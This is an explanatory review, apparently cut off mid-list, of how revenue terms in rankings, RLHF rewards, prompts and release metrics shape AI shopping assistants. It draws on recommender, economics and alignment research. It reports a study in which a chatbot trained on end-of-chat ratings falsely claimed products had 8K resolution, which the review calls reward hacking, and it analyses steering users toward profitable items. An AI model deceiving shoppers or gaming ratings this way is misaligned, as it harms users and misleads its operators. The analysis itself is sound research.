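# Revenue in the reward: what recommender research shows about training AI assistants to serve both users and a business

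## Conversational recommenders, their stakeholders and the places where revenue enters

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large catalogue, the few items a particular person may want. Online shops, streaming services and news sites all use them. A conversational recommender does this through dialogue. For example, someone types that they need headphones for the train, and the system asks a question or two before suggesting a pair. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce replies. They are already widely used, and Amazon reports over 400 million users in a year for its shopping assistant (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*).

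The company that builds such a system decides whether to reward it for helping the user, bringing in money, or both. A revenue term is any part of a score or reward that rises with the company's income. Some revenue terms are an explicit part of how products are ranked, while others don't affect the ranking.

### From a score to a conversation

At its core, a recommender is a scoring function. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, write it as f(u, i, R), which takes a user u, an item i and the record R of past ratings, clicks and purchases, and returns a number. The system sorts the items by that number and shows the top few. In the simplest case, the number predicts how much the user will like the item, so if the record puts item i at least as high as item j for this user, the score must do so too. Anyone with the data can check this. When a shop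 adds other interests to the score, such as fairness to small sellers or its own profit, the score can break this order, and it no longer estimates what the user wants, even though the system still ranks items by it.

A conversational recommender also has to choose when to ask a question and when to recommend something. In *Multi-Objective Intrinsic Reward Learning for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Chu, Wang and Wang describe a system that, at each turn, either asks about an attribute ("Do you like Britpop?") or recommends an item. The conversation ends when the user accepts a recommendation or the turns run out. They train the system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards the ones that bring reward. The only clear signal comes at the end, when the user has or hasn't accepted a recommendation. Earlier designers therefore added rewards for the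 turns in between by hand, for instance by rewarding every question that got a yes and penalising every question that got a no. Chu and colleagues object that a no can be just as useful, since a listener who rejects heavy metal still brings the system closer to "Hey Jude". A hand-made reward can therefore mislead a recommender even when revenue isn't part of it.

They also want both more successful recommendations and shorter conversations, but these goals conflict because extra questions help to find the right item. Training for several goals together is called multi-objective optimisation. Its best results lie on a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, where no goal can improve without another getting worse.

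A conversational recommender chooses what to ask and what to suggest, and one built on a language model also chooses how to describe the item. It can describe the same headphones as "light, with a modest battery" or as "so light you forget them", and both may be true.

### Who has a stake

Academic work on recommenders has mostly judged them by the user's experience alone. Multi-stakeholder recommendation, a term that dates from 2017, also considers other people's interests. *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, a later version of a survey by Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, counts as a stakeholder anyone who influences which recommendations people get or who feels the effects of them, whether a single person or a group. It concentrates on three groups: the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply or back the items, and the organisation that runs the system.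 In a shop these are the user, the seller and the platform. An advertiser is a seller, or someone acting for one, who pays for attention. A sponsored item is one whose selection earns the platform extra money. *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, by Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), adds people who are affected less directly, such as the songwriter who collects royalties when a streaming service recommends a recording, or the children who receive the books that a system suggested to their teacher.

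The interests of user and platform overlap considerably. A platform that takes a commission on every sale earns nothing when a shopper finds nothing worth buying. Their interests conflict when two items earn the platform different amounts and the one that earns more suits the user less. Steering means moving the user towards that item because it benefits the business. Companies rarely discuss this in public, but Burke and colleagues found an exception near the bottom of a Spotify help page. Spotify says there that it puts listener satisfaction first, but that the cost of content, or whether the company can make money from it, may influence recommendations in some cases.

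### How RLHF trains an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers people. Developers usually start by training the model on examples of good replies, then follow three more steps.

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one. Sometimes another language model stands in for the person.
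2. Developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons. It gives each reply a number r, and the usual formula for the chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

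The third step has a brake on it, the KL penalty. For a message x and a reply y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − τ · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the assistant now gives to the reply, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and τ sets the strength of the brake. A reply that has become ten times likelier costs about 2.3τ, so the change has to earn its keep in reward. Developers want the brake because the reward model learned from replies of the sort the original model wrote, and its scores become unreliable far away from them. But the penalty only measures distance from old behaviour. It contains nothing about the user's interests, and a commercial habit that needs no more than a small shift in wording will cost little.

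### Five places where revenue can enter

Suppose a shop sells two pairs of headphones. The plain pair is comfortable and would suit a particular commuter. The more expensive pair is heavier, has better noise cancelling, and earns the shop three times as much. Revenue can affect the assistant's recommendation to the commuter through the ranking score, the training reward, the instructions given to the trained model, the choice of which questions to ask the commuter, or the metric the company uses to choose which version of the model to release.

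The ranking score is the oldest of these. The shop multiplies each item's margin by a revenue weight, λ, and adds the result to the item's predicted appeal. The more expensive pair moves to the top if its extra weighted margin makes up for its lower appeal. Many commercial systems use a cruder method, according to Abdollahpouri and colleagues. These systems rank items for the user as usual and then apply separate "business rules" to incorporate products that are more profitable or on sale. Either way, the commercial element is a number or a rule that somebody inside the company can look up.

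A revenue term in the training reward is harder to find afterwards. Suppose the shop trains its assistant by reinforcement learning and adds a bonus whenever a practice conversation ends with the sale of the more expensive pair. Nobody specifies how the assistant should earn the bonus. Training may lead it to suggest that pair first, ask about noise cancelling, or leave out the weight. The reward acts on the whole conversation, so it can shift all of the assistant's choices together. The resulting pattern is spread through the model's parameters rather than written as a rule that someone could read.

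A company can also influence recommendations without changing the training, by adding its preference to the instructions that a finished model receives before each conversation, for example "where suitable, favour our partner's headphones". This is cheap, and the company can change the instruction with every campaign. The same model can also run without the instruction, which provides a baseline for comparison. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines commercial influence as the change in the probability that a product comes up, compared with what the system would have done without the intervention. If revenue shaped the training itself, there may be no version of the model without that influence to use as a baseline.

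Revenue can also enter through the question an assistant asks. Suppose comfort matters most to the commuter, but the assistant asks only whether noise cancelling matters more than colour. An honest answer then points to the more expensive pair. Li (2026) built a synthetic test of this possibility in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. One model asks a simulated shopper a single question. A separate recommender then receives the catalogue, the original request, the question and the answer, but isn't told which product is sponsored. Any commercial bias must therefore come through the question, and inspecting the recommender's ranking rule would not reveal it.

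Platforms could sell that choice of question. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about running shoes. The user may run on trails or roads and may be experienced or a beginner, with all four combinations equally likely. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and has a base value of $50 per conversion, while the other sells road shoes for beginners and has a base value of $30. Under the paper's assumed conversion rates, the value to advertisers is as follows.

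| What the platform asks first | Expected value of the best ad |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $15.00 |
| Whether the user wants trail shoes | $24.00 |
| Whether the user is an experienced trail runner | $20.25 |

The trail question wins because the platform can then show the trail ad to trail runners and the road ad to everyone else. Here the profitable question is also a sensible one for the user, but the model does not guarantee this, because it maximises value to advertisers. Bhawalkar and colleagues, who work at Google Research and Purdue University, present the idea as theory and make no claim about their employers' plans. They do note that Perplexity, an AI search company, has experimented with sponsored follow-up prompts.

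The release metric is outside the model. Companies commonly compare two versions of a system with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to each and compares the results. Suppose that neither version of the headphone assistant has a revenue term in its score, training or instructions, but one happens to describe the more expensive pair a little more warmly. That version earns 2% more per visitor, so the company releases it to everybody. Over many releases, the assistant could drift towards selling although no one gave it a commercial objective, and an outsider who read all the training code would not see the drift.

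### Direct and indirect revenue terms

Margin, commission and ad clicks are direct revenue terms because each represents money from a particular sale or click. Qiu and Mei record, for example, that OpenAI has tested labelled ads below some ChatGPT replies. The amount varies by item, so a direct term rewards the system more for recommending some headphones than others. Retention (whether users come back or keep paying) and engagement (how much they click, read or chat) are indirect terms. They bring in money later, and the amount depends more on whether the user stays than on which item the user picks. Burke and colleagues' sample list of goals for a music service includes revenue, customer retention and user feedback together as measures of how the platform is doing.

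Indirect terms sometimes conflict less with users' interests than direct ones do. A commuter with sore ears may well shop elsewhere next time, so a reward for retention partly reflects the commuter's interests. Engagement is much more loosely tied to what users want. Chu and colleagues count every extra turn of conversation as effort for the user and train their system to need fewer. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards engagement, measured by the time a simulated user spends on a response. A slow, wandering conversation could therefore lower the reward in the first system and raise it in the second.

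Yang and colleagues also report that satisfaction rose by 17.1% on a set of film dialogues. They calculate satisfaction from engagement and sentiment, two of the three signals in the reward. Training therefore seems to have raised the signals it rewarded, but we can't tell from this result whether anyone found a better film.

### Welfare and the signals that stand in for it

User welfare is how well off a recommendation leaves someone. A company can rarely observe this, so it uses a proxy, a signal it can measure. Satisfaction is what users report, usually at the end of the conversation. Engagement is how much they interact. Revealed choice is what they actually pick or buy, which is evidence of welfare to the extent that they know what they are choosing. The commuter can give the chat five stars before the headphones arrive, keep chatting because the answers are confusing, and buy the more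 expensive pair because nobody mentioned that it was heavy. Even an informed choice may be a poor guide to welfare when tastes and long-term interests conflict, a problem that Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out in systems that recommend food or exercise.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured satisfaction and something close to welfare in the same shoppers. They trained shopping chatbots on judgements made at the end of each conversation, with a larger language model playing the customer and judge. They then recruited 200 people online and gave each a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could not see the products' features, so they had to ask the chatbot about them. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Afterwards, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and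 buyers chose to keep the item or return it.

The researchers had set the requirement, so they could score the outcome themselves. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the shop's lowest price for a suitable product divided by the price the participant paid. For comparison, they trained a second chatbot the same way, except that its judge also saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase.

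| | Judged at the end of the conversation | Judged after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, yet they rated it well above the middle of the scale. In one example from the simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate judgements said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to represent, and it happened even though the training included no revenue term. The purchases were no better than the ratings as evidence of welfare, because the buyers had chosen on false information.

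The experiment was somewhat artificial, because the participants shopped for needs that the researchers had assigned and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. It also used direct preference optimisation, a relative of RLHF that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, though Liang and colleagues saw the same split between ratings and utility in simulations with a reward model. An ordinary shop would find it harder to detect this split, because it does not know what each customer needs. If it had chosen between these two chatbots by their ratings at the end of the conversation, 3.74 and 3.69, it would have had no reason to release the one rated 3.69.

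## Theory: how a weight on revenue changes the recommendation

Suppose for now that the headphone shop can measure exactly how good each pair would be for the commuter. Call this user value U, on a scale from 0 to 1, and call the shop's margin R, in dollars. The shop recommends whichever pair has the highest U + λR. The revenue weight λ is the amount of user value the shop will give up for one more dollar.

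### Switching points

Let A be the plain pair, B the more expensive pair with better noise cancelling, and C a third pair that suits the commuter poorly and has the highest margin.

| Pair | User value | Margin | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | $2 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.74 | $6 | 0.86 | 1.34 |
| C | 0.50 | $9 | 0.68 | 1.40 |

With no revenue weight, the system recommends A. B overtakes A when λ times the extra $4 exceeds the 0.06 of lost user value, which happens at λ = 0.015. C overtakes B when λ times a further $3 exceeds a further loss of 0.24, at λ = 0.08. Between those two points the recommendation stays at B, so the shop could raise λ from 0.02 to 0.07 without affecting this commuter. The second switch loses four times as much user value as the first and earns the shop less. An engineer who saw the first switch triple the margin and draw few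 complaints would have no warning of how much user value the second would lose.

The direction of the effect is the same in any catalogue: a higher λ never lowers the margin of the winning item and never raises its user value. To see why, let x win at λ and x′ win at a higher weight λ′. Then

U(x) + λR(x) ≥ U(x′) + λR(x′)

U(x′) + λ′R(x′) ≥ U(x) + λ′R(x)

Adding these lines and cancelling leaves (λ′ − λ)(R(x′) − R(x)) ≥ 0, so the margin can't have fallen. The first line then shows that user value can't have risen. The same algebra shows that the user never loses more than λ times the extra margin. At λ = 0.02, the most anyone could lose in this shop is 0.02 × $7, or 0.14, which rules out C. This limit holds only if U is right.

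### Small weights and smooth choices

Some choices are a matter of degree, such as how much of a reply to spend on noise cancelling. Let x be the emphasis on noise cancelling beyond what is best for the commuter. Suppose that user value is 0.80 − x²/2 and that each unit of x brings the shop another $4. Then U + λR is highest at x = 4λ. At λ = 0.01, the commuter loses 0.0008 and the shop gains 16 cents. Doubling λ to 0.02 doubles the shop's gain to 32 cents but quadruples the commuter's loss to 0.0032.

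This loss is second-order because user value is flat at its peak, so the first small step away reduces it very little. Something similar happens with a fixed catalogue and many different users. A small λ changes the recommendation only for people who were nearly indifferent between two items. The number of these people and the amount each one loses both grow with λ, so the total harm grows roughly with the square of λ.

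That is probably the best theoretical argument for tolerating a small revenue term. But it assumes the company starts at the user's true optimum, and a company that works from a proxy may not. Suppose each unit of x also leaves the commuter 0.5 worse off in a way that the shop's measure misses, perhaps because the extra talk of noise cancelling leaves less room to mention the pair's weight. The loss at λ = 0.01 is then 0.0208, 26 times as large as before, and it grows in proportion to λ from the start.

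### The same weight in RLHF

An assistant trained with RLHF samples from many possible replies instead of always giving the top-scoring one. For the objective with a KL penalty of strength τ, a standard result gives the best achievable probabilities:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Now set the reward r to U + λR, and compare a reply that recommends B with one that recommends A. Z(x) cancels, leaving

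log[π(B)/π(A)] = log[π₀(B)/π₀(A)] + (U_B − U_A)/τ + λ(R_B − R_A)/τ

The revenue term therefore shifts the log-odds by λ times the revenue difference, divided by τ. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the original model is equally likely to recommend A and B. Training on user value alone gives B log-odds of −0.06/0.1 = −0.6 against A, so B gets 35% of the recommendations that go to A or B. A revenue weight of 0.02 adds 0.02 × 4/0.1 = 0.8, which raises the log-odds to 0.2 and B's share to 55%.

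A ranking system at λ = 0.02 would recommend B every time, so sampling softens the effect of the revenue term here. At lower weights, sampling strengthens it. Any λ below 0.015 leaves the ranking system's recommendation unchanged, but at λ = 0.01 the trained assistant already recommends B 45% of the time. The assistant has no threshold below which the revenue term has no effect. Sampling also means the assistant sometimes recommends C, which the ranking system would never do at λ = 0.02. If all three pairs start out equally likely, the revenue term raises C's share from about 3% to 8%.

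Weakening the KL penalty can help or hurt users, depending on the reward. If τ falls to 0.05, B's share drops to 23% without a revenue term but rises to 60% with λ = 0.02. A team that found a weaker penalty good for users could therefore find it bad for them after adding revenue to the reward.

The formula also suggests which habits will change first. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.2, whatever they were before. Suppose the original model tells a certain profitable lie once in ten thousand conversations, and the lie doesn't change the measured user value. If the lie brings in an extra $4, it becomes about twice as common but is still very rare. If the model already names the more expensive pair first in half of its replies, the same increase in log-odds raises that share to 69%. At modest weights, then, most of the change is in things the model already did often,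 such as ordering products or choosing adjectives, and no single instance of these looks like misconduct.

This analysis describes the result of perfect optimisation. Real training stops earlier and uses an estimate of U, and the weights in real runs depend on how each team scales its rewards.

### A weight or a floor

Instead of choosing λ, the shop could set a floor on user value, say 0.70, and earn as much as possible without going below it. That selects B, as a weight of 0.02 does. In smooth problems with a single best balance, every floor has a λ that gives the same answer.

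The two methods can recommend different products when margins change. Suppose the maker of C offers a commission that raises the shop's margin to $20. C's weighted score becomes 0.90, which beats B's 0.86. Under a fixed λ, a sponsor can overcome any gap in user value by paying a large enough commission, but the floor still excludes C. However, the floor ignores differences in user value above it. If a new pair arrives with a user value of 0.70 and a margin of $6.01, it displaces B, and the commuter loses 0.04 in user value so that the shop can earn one more cent. With a weight of 0.02, B would still score higher than the new pair.

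A floor on user value can also select a compromise that no weight on revenue would. A pair with a user value of 0.60 and a $7 margin would win with a floor of 0.60, but it would lose to B or C at every λ, even though neither is better on both counts.

Das, Mathieu and Ricketts (2009), in *Maximizing profit using recommender systems*, worked out an early version of such a floor. Their vendor has a good prediction of how a customer would rate each item, but can display different ratings. The displayed ratings r must stay similar to the predicted ratings c on the Dice coefficient, 2Σcr/(Σc² + Σr²), which equals 1 when the two lists are identical. Above a chosen threshold the customer goes on trusting the vendor, and in the simpler of their two settings buys each item with a probability proportional to its displayed rating. For a threshold θ, the most profitable displayed rating is

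r_i = c_i/θ + k·p_i

where p_i is the profit on the item and k depends on the threshold and on the overall size of the ratings and profits. So the floor has turned back into a weighted sum, with k in the role of λ. At a threshold of 0.9, Das and colleagues calculate that profit rises by at least 22%. That is a cautious figure, since the fuller expression they derive it from gives at least 59%.

A similarity of 0.9 still allows enough distortion to reverse the order of two products. Suppose a customer would rate A at 4 out of 10 and B at 3, and the margins are $2 and $6 as before. The formula gives displayed ratings of 5.2 for A and 5.6 for B. Both ratings are inflated and B now ranks first, yet the displayed ratings are still 90% similar to the customer's own. The constraint limits the total distortion of the ratings, but a customer who buys one pair of headphones mostly cares which one comes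 first.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for language models with a much stricter floor. The model first writes an answer with no advertising. The platform then places marked, pre-written ads in the gaps between passages, without changing the sentences or their order. Advertisers bid on broad genres such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the conversation. The platform estimates how well each genre fits each gap and scales the bids accordingly. If a hotel chain bids $2 and the gap after a paragraph on accommodation has an 80% chance of matching the genre, the bid counts as $1.60 there. An auction then charges each winner for the value its presence takes from other bidders, which makes honest bidding close to the best strategy.

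This keeps the revenue weight away from the text of the answer, so the ads can't change which headphones the assistant recommends. This protection holds only if the company also keeps advertising income out of the reward for the model that writes the answer. Otherwise, training could favour travel answers with three paragraphs about hotels, because they create more valuable gaps for ads, even if the platform never edits the answers themselves.

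The auction's goal also leaves out the user. Xu and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of the advertisers' and the platform's utilities. They measure whether an ad fits the surrounding text, but an ad for a bad hotel can fit perfectly. In their survey of 48 people, 65% rated ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% rated them acceptable.

### What a floor protects when quality is a proxy

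So far we have assumed that the shop knows U. In practice it has only a few signals, which leave out parts of U. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens to the parts left out when a system optimises the rest hard enough.

In their example, the designer of a content recommender cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure.

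Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and no amount can go below zero. Optimisation first raises the total to 20, the highest possible, when all four amounts reach 5. But the system keeps shifting attention to revenue and engagement, because doing so still raises its reward. It ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for diversity or well-being. The total is now 14.1, lower than at the start. The measured part rises steadily from 2 to 14.1 throughout, so a company that tracks only that part would see only improvement.

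If an attribute omitted from the reward is still above its minimum, the system can cut it a little and use the freed resources to raise something the reward includes. The system therefore doesn't settle until every omitted attribute has reached its minimum. Whether people end up worse off than before depends on how low that minimum is and on whether the gains elsewhere have diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large under fairly broad conditions of this kind.

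The same applies to a floor on measured quality. Suppose the shop maximises revenue while keeping end-of-chat ratings above some level, and the ratings don't capture how the headphones feel after an hour. The system can then recommend less comfortable headphones that bring in more revenue without lowering the ratings, so the floor doesn't protect comfort. The first of Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots would likewise have met a floor of 3.7 on immediate ratings, even though its average utility for customers was negative.

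The theorem assumes that the system can trade away the omitted attribute. If customers try the headphones on before they rate the conversation, comfort and ratings rise and fall together, and the floor protects both. The theorem also assumes that the system optimises for a long time. A strong KL penalty might stop it while the total is near its peak of 20, but the company can't see the total, so it doesn't know where the peak is.

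Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold constant every attribute the reward omits. Any gain in the reward is then a real gain, provided the reward values the measured attributes as people do. Ad insertion holds the wording of an answer constant. Doing the same for comfort, regret or trust is much harder, because the designer has to know what to hold constant. The second is to keep revising the reward to cover whatever people currently care about most at the margin. A shop might add returns to its reward when they become a problem, and later do the same with complaints. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions improve utility if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

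### Reputation as a safeguard

Arguably, a company will choose a sensible λ without being forced to, because a shop that recommends bad headphones loses customers. Das and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they assume that trust stays constant above their threshold, although simulations can relax that assumption. In *Economic Recommender Systems*, a review of 135 papers, De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) warn that too strong a bias towards profitable items can drive customers away.

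Economists have studied the same question in human brokers. In Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, an adviser knows the probability q that product A suits a customer better than product B. The two sellers pay commissions f_A and f_B. A good match is worth w more to the adviser than a bad one, whether because of conscience, fines or reputation. The adviser recommends A whenever q is at least

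1/2 − (f_A − f_B)/(2w)

This is the U + λR rule again, with the chance of a good match as U, the commission as R, and λ equal to 1/w. If A's commission is $4 higher than B's and w is $20, the adviser recommends A even with only a 40% chance that it is the better match. If w is $5, a 10% chance is enough.

Reputation therefore matters to the extent that it raises w. In one version of the model, everyone learns whether the product suited the customer, and an adviser who gave bad advice loses all future business. The discounted value of that future business then takes the place of w. This works well for a patient adviser in a growing market, but less well for one who needs money now.

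It also works less well if bad advice often goes unnoticed. Suppose the future business is worth $50 but customers discover only one bad match in ten. The expected penalty is then $5, which puts the adviser back at the 10% cutoff. A commuter can tell that a pair of headphones hurts, but it is much harder to find out whether the assistant passed over a better pair, especially if every conversation is private and different.

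Inderst and Ottaviani find one situation in which a weak reputation does not harm the advice. If the two products cost the same to supply, both sellers offer the same commission, and the adviser recommends the better match however small w is. The difference between commissions, rather than their size, distorts the advice. If one product is cheaper to supply, a slight tilt towards it can even be efficient. But efficiency in this model means the total gain of everyone involved. The sellers set prices that take the customer's entire expected benefit, so a more efficient recommendation leaves the average customer no better off.

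*When Liability is Not Enough* (2022) shows that bonuses that don't rise in proportion to sales bias advice even when the firms are identical. An adviser who is one sale short of a brand's quarterly bonus has a reason to recommend that brand to the next customer, whoever that is. A training reward that includes a sales target could create the same incentive.

Commissions can also affect how much effort an adviser puts into learning what the customer needs. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2010) let the adviser choose this effort. Once the commission is at least as large as what the adviser loses from a bad match, the adviser always recommends the product that carries the commission and has no reason to learn anything. Customers who don't suspect this aren't charged for the advice directly, but pay for it through a higher product price. A conversational recommender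 in the same position would stop asking questions or ask them only as a formality.

The same model contains an argument for commissions. Suppose a product suits only a few people. An adviser who earns nothing extra from it may recommend the standard option to everyone and never check who the exceptions are. A moderate commission makes checking worthwhile, and the advice can improve overall even though it is now biased. So a small revenue term could lead an assistant to ask a useful question it would otherwise skip.

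*Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows that a firm may recommend a product to people it doesn't suit even if the firm announces its recommendation policy, keeps to it, and faces perfectly rational customers. The reputation argument seems safest under these assumptions, because customers know exactly what the company is doing.

Suppose a shop has 100 visitors and sells headphones that cost it $75 a pair to supply. Seventy visitors are flexible and value any pair at $90. The other thirty are picky. The headphones are worth $110 to fifteen of them and $30 to the other fifteen, and only the shop can tell the two groups apart. If the shop charges $90 and recommends honestly, it sells 85 pairs and earns $1,275. The fifteen picky customers who buy each get headphones worth $20 more to them than the price.

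The shop can earn more by also recommending the headphones to five of the badly matched customers. A picky customer who gets a recommendation now has a 75% chance of a good match, so the headphones are worth 0.75 × $110 + 0.25 × $30 = $90 on average. That is exactly the price, so all twenty buy. The shop earns $1,350, and five people have paid $90 for something worth $30 to them. The shop behaved as everyone expected, so nobody was deceived about its policy and its reputation doesn't suffer.

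With these numbers, a third option, charging picky customers $110 and sending flexible ones to a less convenient sales channel, earns only $875. The ranking changes when picky customers are common enough. Peitz and Sobolev find that forcing recommendations to be fully honest sometimes raises total welfare and sometimes lowers it, because prices change in response.

Reputation therefore looks like a partial safeguard. It discourages steering that customers can later recognise and blame on the company, but does little to discourage other steering.

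### When sellers and prices respond

The U + λR rule treats the catalogue as fixed, but sellers can react to the rule. The maker of B could raise its price and pass part of the increase on to the shop as margin. If λ times the extra margin is more than the fall in user value, B moves up the ranking even though it is now a worse deal for the user. De Biasio and colleagues also mention the risk that rewarding high margins could push sellers to raise prices.

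de Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, show that the reaction can go either way. They study an intermediary that owns one of two competing sellers and sends some customers to it who would have been better off with the other. The outcome depends on how a seller makes its offer more attractive. If it does so mainly by cutting its price, what is good for customers is bad for the seller's margin. The favoured seller has customers arriving anyway, so it raises its price. Customers lose twice, through a worse match and a worse deal.

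Now suppose the two sellers are free websites funded by advertising, and better content makes readers more valuable to advertisers. The favoured site gets more readers, so it gains more from improving its content. The better content may make up for the bad matches, so readers as a whole can end up better off with a biased intermediary than with a neutral one. De Cornière and Taylor find that warning customers about bias or breaking up the company helps only in the first case, and that forcing the intermediary to give both sellers equal prominence is ineffective in both.

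Headphones that compete on price belong to the first case. An assistant's own quality may be closer to the second, because advertising can pay for a better model. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) analyses a single company that sells access to a language model and chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. Advertising makes answers less useful, for instance by biasing a product comparison, but it earns more when the underlying service is better.

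Without advertising, this company deliberately leaves some people unserved, because a good cheap plan would tempt premium customers to downgrade. If people's valuations of quality are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the company does best by offering nothing useful to the bottom half. Advertising income can make it worthwhile to serve some of them, and some people on plans with full advertising benefit as a result.

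When the company also sells partly ad-supported and ad-free plans, advertising costs premium customers money even though they never see the ads. The partly ad-supported plans become worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. This makes them less attractive to premium customers, so the company can charge those customers more for the same ad-free service. A test that compared answers with and without ads would miss this loss, because the ad-free answers haven't changed.

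In the model, limits on advertising can also be too strict. A ban removes the income that pays for the lowest tier of service, while unlimited advertising degrades that service. Ji and colleagues find cases where a moderate cap leaves consumers best off in total. The best cap depends on how much advertising harms the answers and how much extra advertising income a better answer brings in. They assume both relationships rather than measure them.

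## Simulations of profit-aware recommenders

The theory predicts which way a revenue weight pushes recommendations, but not how much users would lose in a catalogue of thousands of items. To estimate that, most researchers replay old data or simulate customers. De Biasio and colleagues reviewed 135 papers and found five evaluation methods: predicting past choices, simulation, econometric modelling, user studies and A/B tests. Only the last two record how real people react to the recommendations. Nine papers used A/B tests and four used user studies. From these 13, the review collects results on page views, clicks, conversions, sales, revenue and profit. Some user studies also looked at trust, but the review lists no measure of whether people ended up better off.

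The most common method tests how well a recommender predicts past choices. Researchers hide some of each person's purchases or ratings, train the recommender on the rest, and count how many of the hidden items appear in its top recommendations. Suppose the commuter bought the more expensive headphones last year because the shop listed them first, and has had sore ears ever since. The test would still count recommending those headphones as a hit and recommending the plain pair as a miss. The usual offline measure of profit has the same problem, because it adds up the margins on the hits. It also can't show whether a recommendation would change what anyone buys.

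### Re-ranking films by profit

In *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (2017), Jannach and Adomavicius estimated the trade-off using MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The data contain no profits, so they assigned each film a random profit between $0 and $4, drawn from a bell curve centred on $2. A standard algorithm then predicted how each user would rate each film. Their re-ranking rule removes every film with a predicted rating below a threshold, sorts the rest by profit and shows the user the top ten. The threshold sets a minimum user value for each film, whereas Das and colleagues set a minimum for the displayed ratings as a whole.

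In the first simulation, every user buys one film from the list.

| Lowest predicted rating allowed | Average profit per user | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No re-ranking | about $2 | none |
| 4.5 | about $3 | minimal |
| 4.0 | over $3.60 | under 10% |

The 50% increase in profit with almost no loss of accuracy depends on profits being assigned at random, regardless of users' tastes. If the algorithm predicts that someone would rate 80 films above 4.5, the service can recommend the ten most profitable of them, and some will be very profitable by chance. In a real shop, the most appealing items may earn less. De Biasio and colleagues mention that popular items sometimes have lower margins, and in that case the same gain in profit would reduce accuracy more.

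Few researchers can check this, because companies keep their margins secret. The review lists 21 datasets that researchers in this area often use, and only one, an example database from Microsoft, includes profits.

In the second simulation, a purchase is no longer guaranteed. The chance of a sale falls exponentially as the predicted rating falls. Average profit peaks at a threshold of about 4.5. Without re-ranking, the service earns $1.30 per user, less than at any threshold Jannach and Adomavicius plot.

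The most profitable threshold depends on how quickly sales are assumed to fall as the threshold is lowered. In the first simulation, lowering it from 4.5 to 4.0 raises profit per sale by about a fifth, so the change increases total profit unless it loses more than about one sale in six. If sales had been assumed to fall more slowly, the most profitable threshold would have been lower. Jannach and Adomavicius describe their assumptions about purchases as highly simplified and present the result as a sign of economic potential. Effects on users appear only as lost sales, so someone who buys a worse film than they could have had counts as a success.

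### How simulated customers gain and lose trust

A disappointed customer may also buy less next month. Companies care about such long-term effects, but academics generally cannot test them, according to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025). *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach, 2022) instead simulates them with an agent-based model, in which many simulated individuals each follow simple rules. The model has one film service, 9,742 films and 610 customers, each of whom starts with the ratings of a real MovieLens user. Profits are again random, this time centred on 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

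The model runs for 1,000 steps. At each step, the service recommends ten films the customer hasn't bought. In the basic version, the following then happens.

1. The customer decides whether to buy a film. The probability of buying equals the customer's trust in the service, a number between 0 and 1.
2. A customer who buys picks one of the ten films, and is more likely to pick one near the top of the list.
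3. The film turns out to be as good as the service predicted, give or take a small random error.
4. The customer compares the film with a threshold. In the main runs, a film is satisfying only if it is as good as the top quarter of the films still available to that customer.
5. The customer squares the gap between the film and the threshold, and adds the result to a running total of good experiences, α, or bad ones, β. Trust is α/(α + β).

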